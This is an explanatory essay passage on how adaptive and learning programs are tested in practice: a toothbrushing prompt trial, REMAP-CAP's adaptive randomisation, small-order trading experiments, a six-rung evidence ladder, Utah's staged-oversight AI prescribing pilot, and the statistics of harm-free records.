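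To test whether the program had learned anything, Trella and colleagues built a simulator from the records of the 72 people with usable data. They removed the effect of prompts in one situation at a time and reran the program 500 times. For people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts lately and had not opened the app the day before, the real program's evidence that evening prompts helped was stronger than chance would explain. It also learned that morning prompts did not help people who already brushed well and used the app. In a third situation, its estimates rose steadily, which looked like success. The simulations produced the same pattern when prompts had no effect, so a learning curve from a live system can be as misleading as a backtest.

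Trella and colleagues left the main analysis of health effects to separate work, so their results show that a program can learn during a trial but don't establish that it improved participants' dental health. The prompts may also have come at poor times. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), which uses data from the same trial, notes that the decision times were fixed throughout.

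The trial also needed plans for ordinary software failures. The learning service went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. Their phones kept working because every morning the program had been sending each one a schedule for the next 70 days. If the program could not build a schedule, it sent each prompt with 50% probability, which is a reasonable fallback for toothbrushing reminders but would be dangerous for insulin.

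### Shifting patients towards the better treatment

Researchers who study life-threatening illness can't randomise the same patient thousands of times, but they can use early results to change how they assign treatments to later patients. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in severe pneumonia, does this for several kinds of treatment at once, so one patient can help answer questions about both antibiotics and steroids. At regular intervals, its statisticians recalculate the probability that each treatment is best. New patients are then more likely to get the treatments that are doing well.

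Suppose 30 of 100 patients have died on treatment A and 20 of 100 on treatment B. The probability that B is better is about 95%. If 95% of the next patients got B, so few would get A that it would take a long time to discover whether B's lead was luck. A less extreme rule assigns treatments in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities of being better, which gives B to 81% of patients.

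In 2021 the trial's researchers reported results for two arthritis drugs, tocilizumab and sarilumab, in critically ill people with COVID-19. In the usual-care group, 35.8% died in hospital, compared with 28.0% on tocilizumab and 22.2% on sarilumab, although only 45 patients in that comparison received sarilumab. The probability of benefit exceeded the trial's 99% threshold for both drugs. The researchers had an answer within a year of starting to test the drugs because the trial was already running when the pandemic began and because the effect was large. Detecting a difference of only two percentage points would still take thousands of patients, even with adaptive odds.

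Changing the odds can also create a false effect. If doctors get better at treating a new disease, later patients will survive more often. If most later patients also get B, B will look better even if it does nothing. REMAP-CAP's analysis therefore adjusts for when each patient joined. The trial also compares only treatments that doctors already consider reasonable, as equipoise requires, so it can help choose between known options but not search for new ones.

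### Small orders in a live market

A trading firm can randomly assign small orders to its current policy or a new one. Suppose each order is worth $10,000, the firm wants to detect a 0.02% difference in trading costs, and costs vary between orders with a standard deviation of 0.2%. By the same formula as for clinical trials, it needs about 1,570 orders for each policy. If the new policy is 0.02% worse, the orders placed under it cost an extra $2 each on average, or about $3,100 in total. This is cheap enough to repeat often. If the firm uses only orders it would have placed anyway, it has a legitimate reason for each one and is less likely to look like a market manipulator.

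Pre-trade limits on positions, order sizes and the number of orders protect the firm if the new policy goes badly wrong. They must be able to block orders, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not do.

Small orders provide little evidence of how the policy would handle large ones. Under the square-root law, an order 100 times as large moves the price about ten times as far, and it gives other traders much more reason to respond. The firm therefore has to raise the limits in steps and measure costs again at each size.

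### The evidence ladder

These experiments come late in the process that Zhao proposed for healthcare in September 2026. The evidence ladder has six rungs:

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the program's task match the clinical problem? | Reasons for the choice of states, actions and reward |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for confounding, missing data and rare treatments |
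| Estimation | Does the policy seem better than present care? | Several off-policy estimates and simple rules for comparison |
| Stress testing | Does it still work under plausible changes? | Results by subgroup, after shifts in practice and in worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real use? | Silent trials, micro-randomised trials and controlled rollout |
| Lifecycle | Does it keep helping? | Monitoring, repeated audits and plans for withdrawal |

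A higher rung doesn't replace a lower one. For example, a perfect trial of a program that rewards early discharge would show only that it discharges patients sooner. Most research stops well short of a trial. OVISS, for instance, reached the estimation rung with some stress testing. The ladder is a proposal based on a literature review, and Zhao did not test whether projects that follow it harm fewer patients.

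The fifth rung begins with silent deployment, in which the program runs but nobody acts on its output. This reveals practical faults that don't show up in old records. For example, the result of a blood test taken at 10:00 may not reach the program until 11:30, although the historical record makes it look available at 10:00. Silent deployment also shows how often the program would disagree with doctors, but not whether its advice would help, because every patient still gets the care their doctors choose.

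In a controlled rollout, some doctors or hospitals begin to use the program's advice while others continue as before. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, as in the vasopressin trial. Doctors may ignore or modify the advice, so the rollout measures the combined policy of doctor and program. Zhao therefore wants studies to specify when doctors can override the program and how the analysis will treat those cases. Even excellent advice won't help if doctors get so many alerts that they stop reading them.

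### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which a program from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. In the first, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). In the second, the program issues prescriptions itself for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the program has passed to a human. ABC News describes a 10% sample each month, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly checks.

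The program moves to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. A shield limits the program to preapproved treatments. The program does not offer oral drugs or treat severe acne.

The pilot is a way to stage oversight, not a training method. Neither report describes the program as trying uncertain treatments to learn from the results. The agreement target would even penalize the program for prescribing a better treatment than the physicians chose. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is also a rough measure, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The Utah Department of Commerce requires higher agreement from Legion, another company with a program that renews prescriptions. Legion's program must exceed 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000.

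Some doctors do not find staged review reassuring. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that recommended suspending an earlier pilot, in which a program from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer about the first stage, when a physician can stop each mistake, but it doesn't settle whether the results of that stage will justify letting the program act alone.

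### What 500 uneventful cases can show

A record without accidents is weaker evidence than it looks. If each case has a probability p of serious harm, and cases are independent, the probability of no serious harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is approximately

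p = 3/n

By the rule of three, if 500 cases pass without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or one in 167. With 100 cases, it could be 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 cases without serious harm. If one accident occurs, they need about 47,000 cases without a second.

The rule also assumes that someone would notice the harm. In the first stage of the Utah pilot, physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it, so a clean record partly reflects their skill. By the third stage, a 10% sample would miss nine out of ten errors that patients don't report. A limit of 0.6% may be acceptable for an acne cream, since doctors know from long experience what the approved treatments can do. But the same 500 cases would not rule out that a program controlling vasopressors kills several patients in every 1,000.

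### The cost of waiting

Caution can also harm people. The new treatment in the earlier intensive care example would save about 1,100 lives a year, so an extra year of testing would mean about 1,100 more deaths. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, makes a similar argument about access, saying AI will matter most where people would otherwise get no care.

The reply is that nobody knows in advance which treatments are like the one in the example. Suppose ten policies look equally promising in old records. If one would save 1,100 lives a year, two would each cause 1,100 deaths, and the rest would do nothing, then adopting all ten would cause a net 1,100 deaths a year. If five would each save 1,100 lives and only one would cause 1,100 deaths, adopting all ten would save a net 4,400 lives a year, and many people would die during the wait for a trial. So the disagreement is largely about how often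 promising policies work. The evidence from reinforcement learning in medicine is thin, but the stroke registry and the vasopressin trial are discouraging.

The objection is stronger against applying the same caution to everything. A patient whose acne cream irritates the skin can stop using it, so it makes sense to start with a few hundred patients and look for rarer problems during wider use. But correcting a wrong dose later does not help a patient who has already died from it. Even dangerous treatments can be tested without making everyone wait. In a randomised rollout, some patients get the new treatment from the first day, and comparing them with the others shows whether it was worth having.
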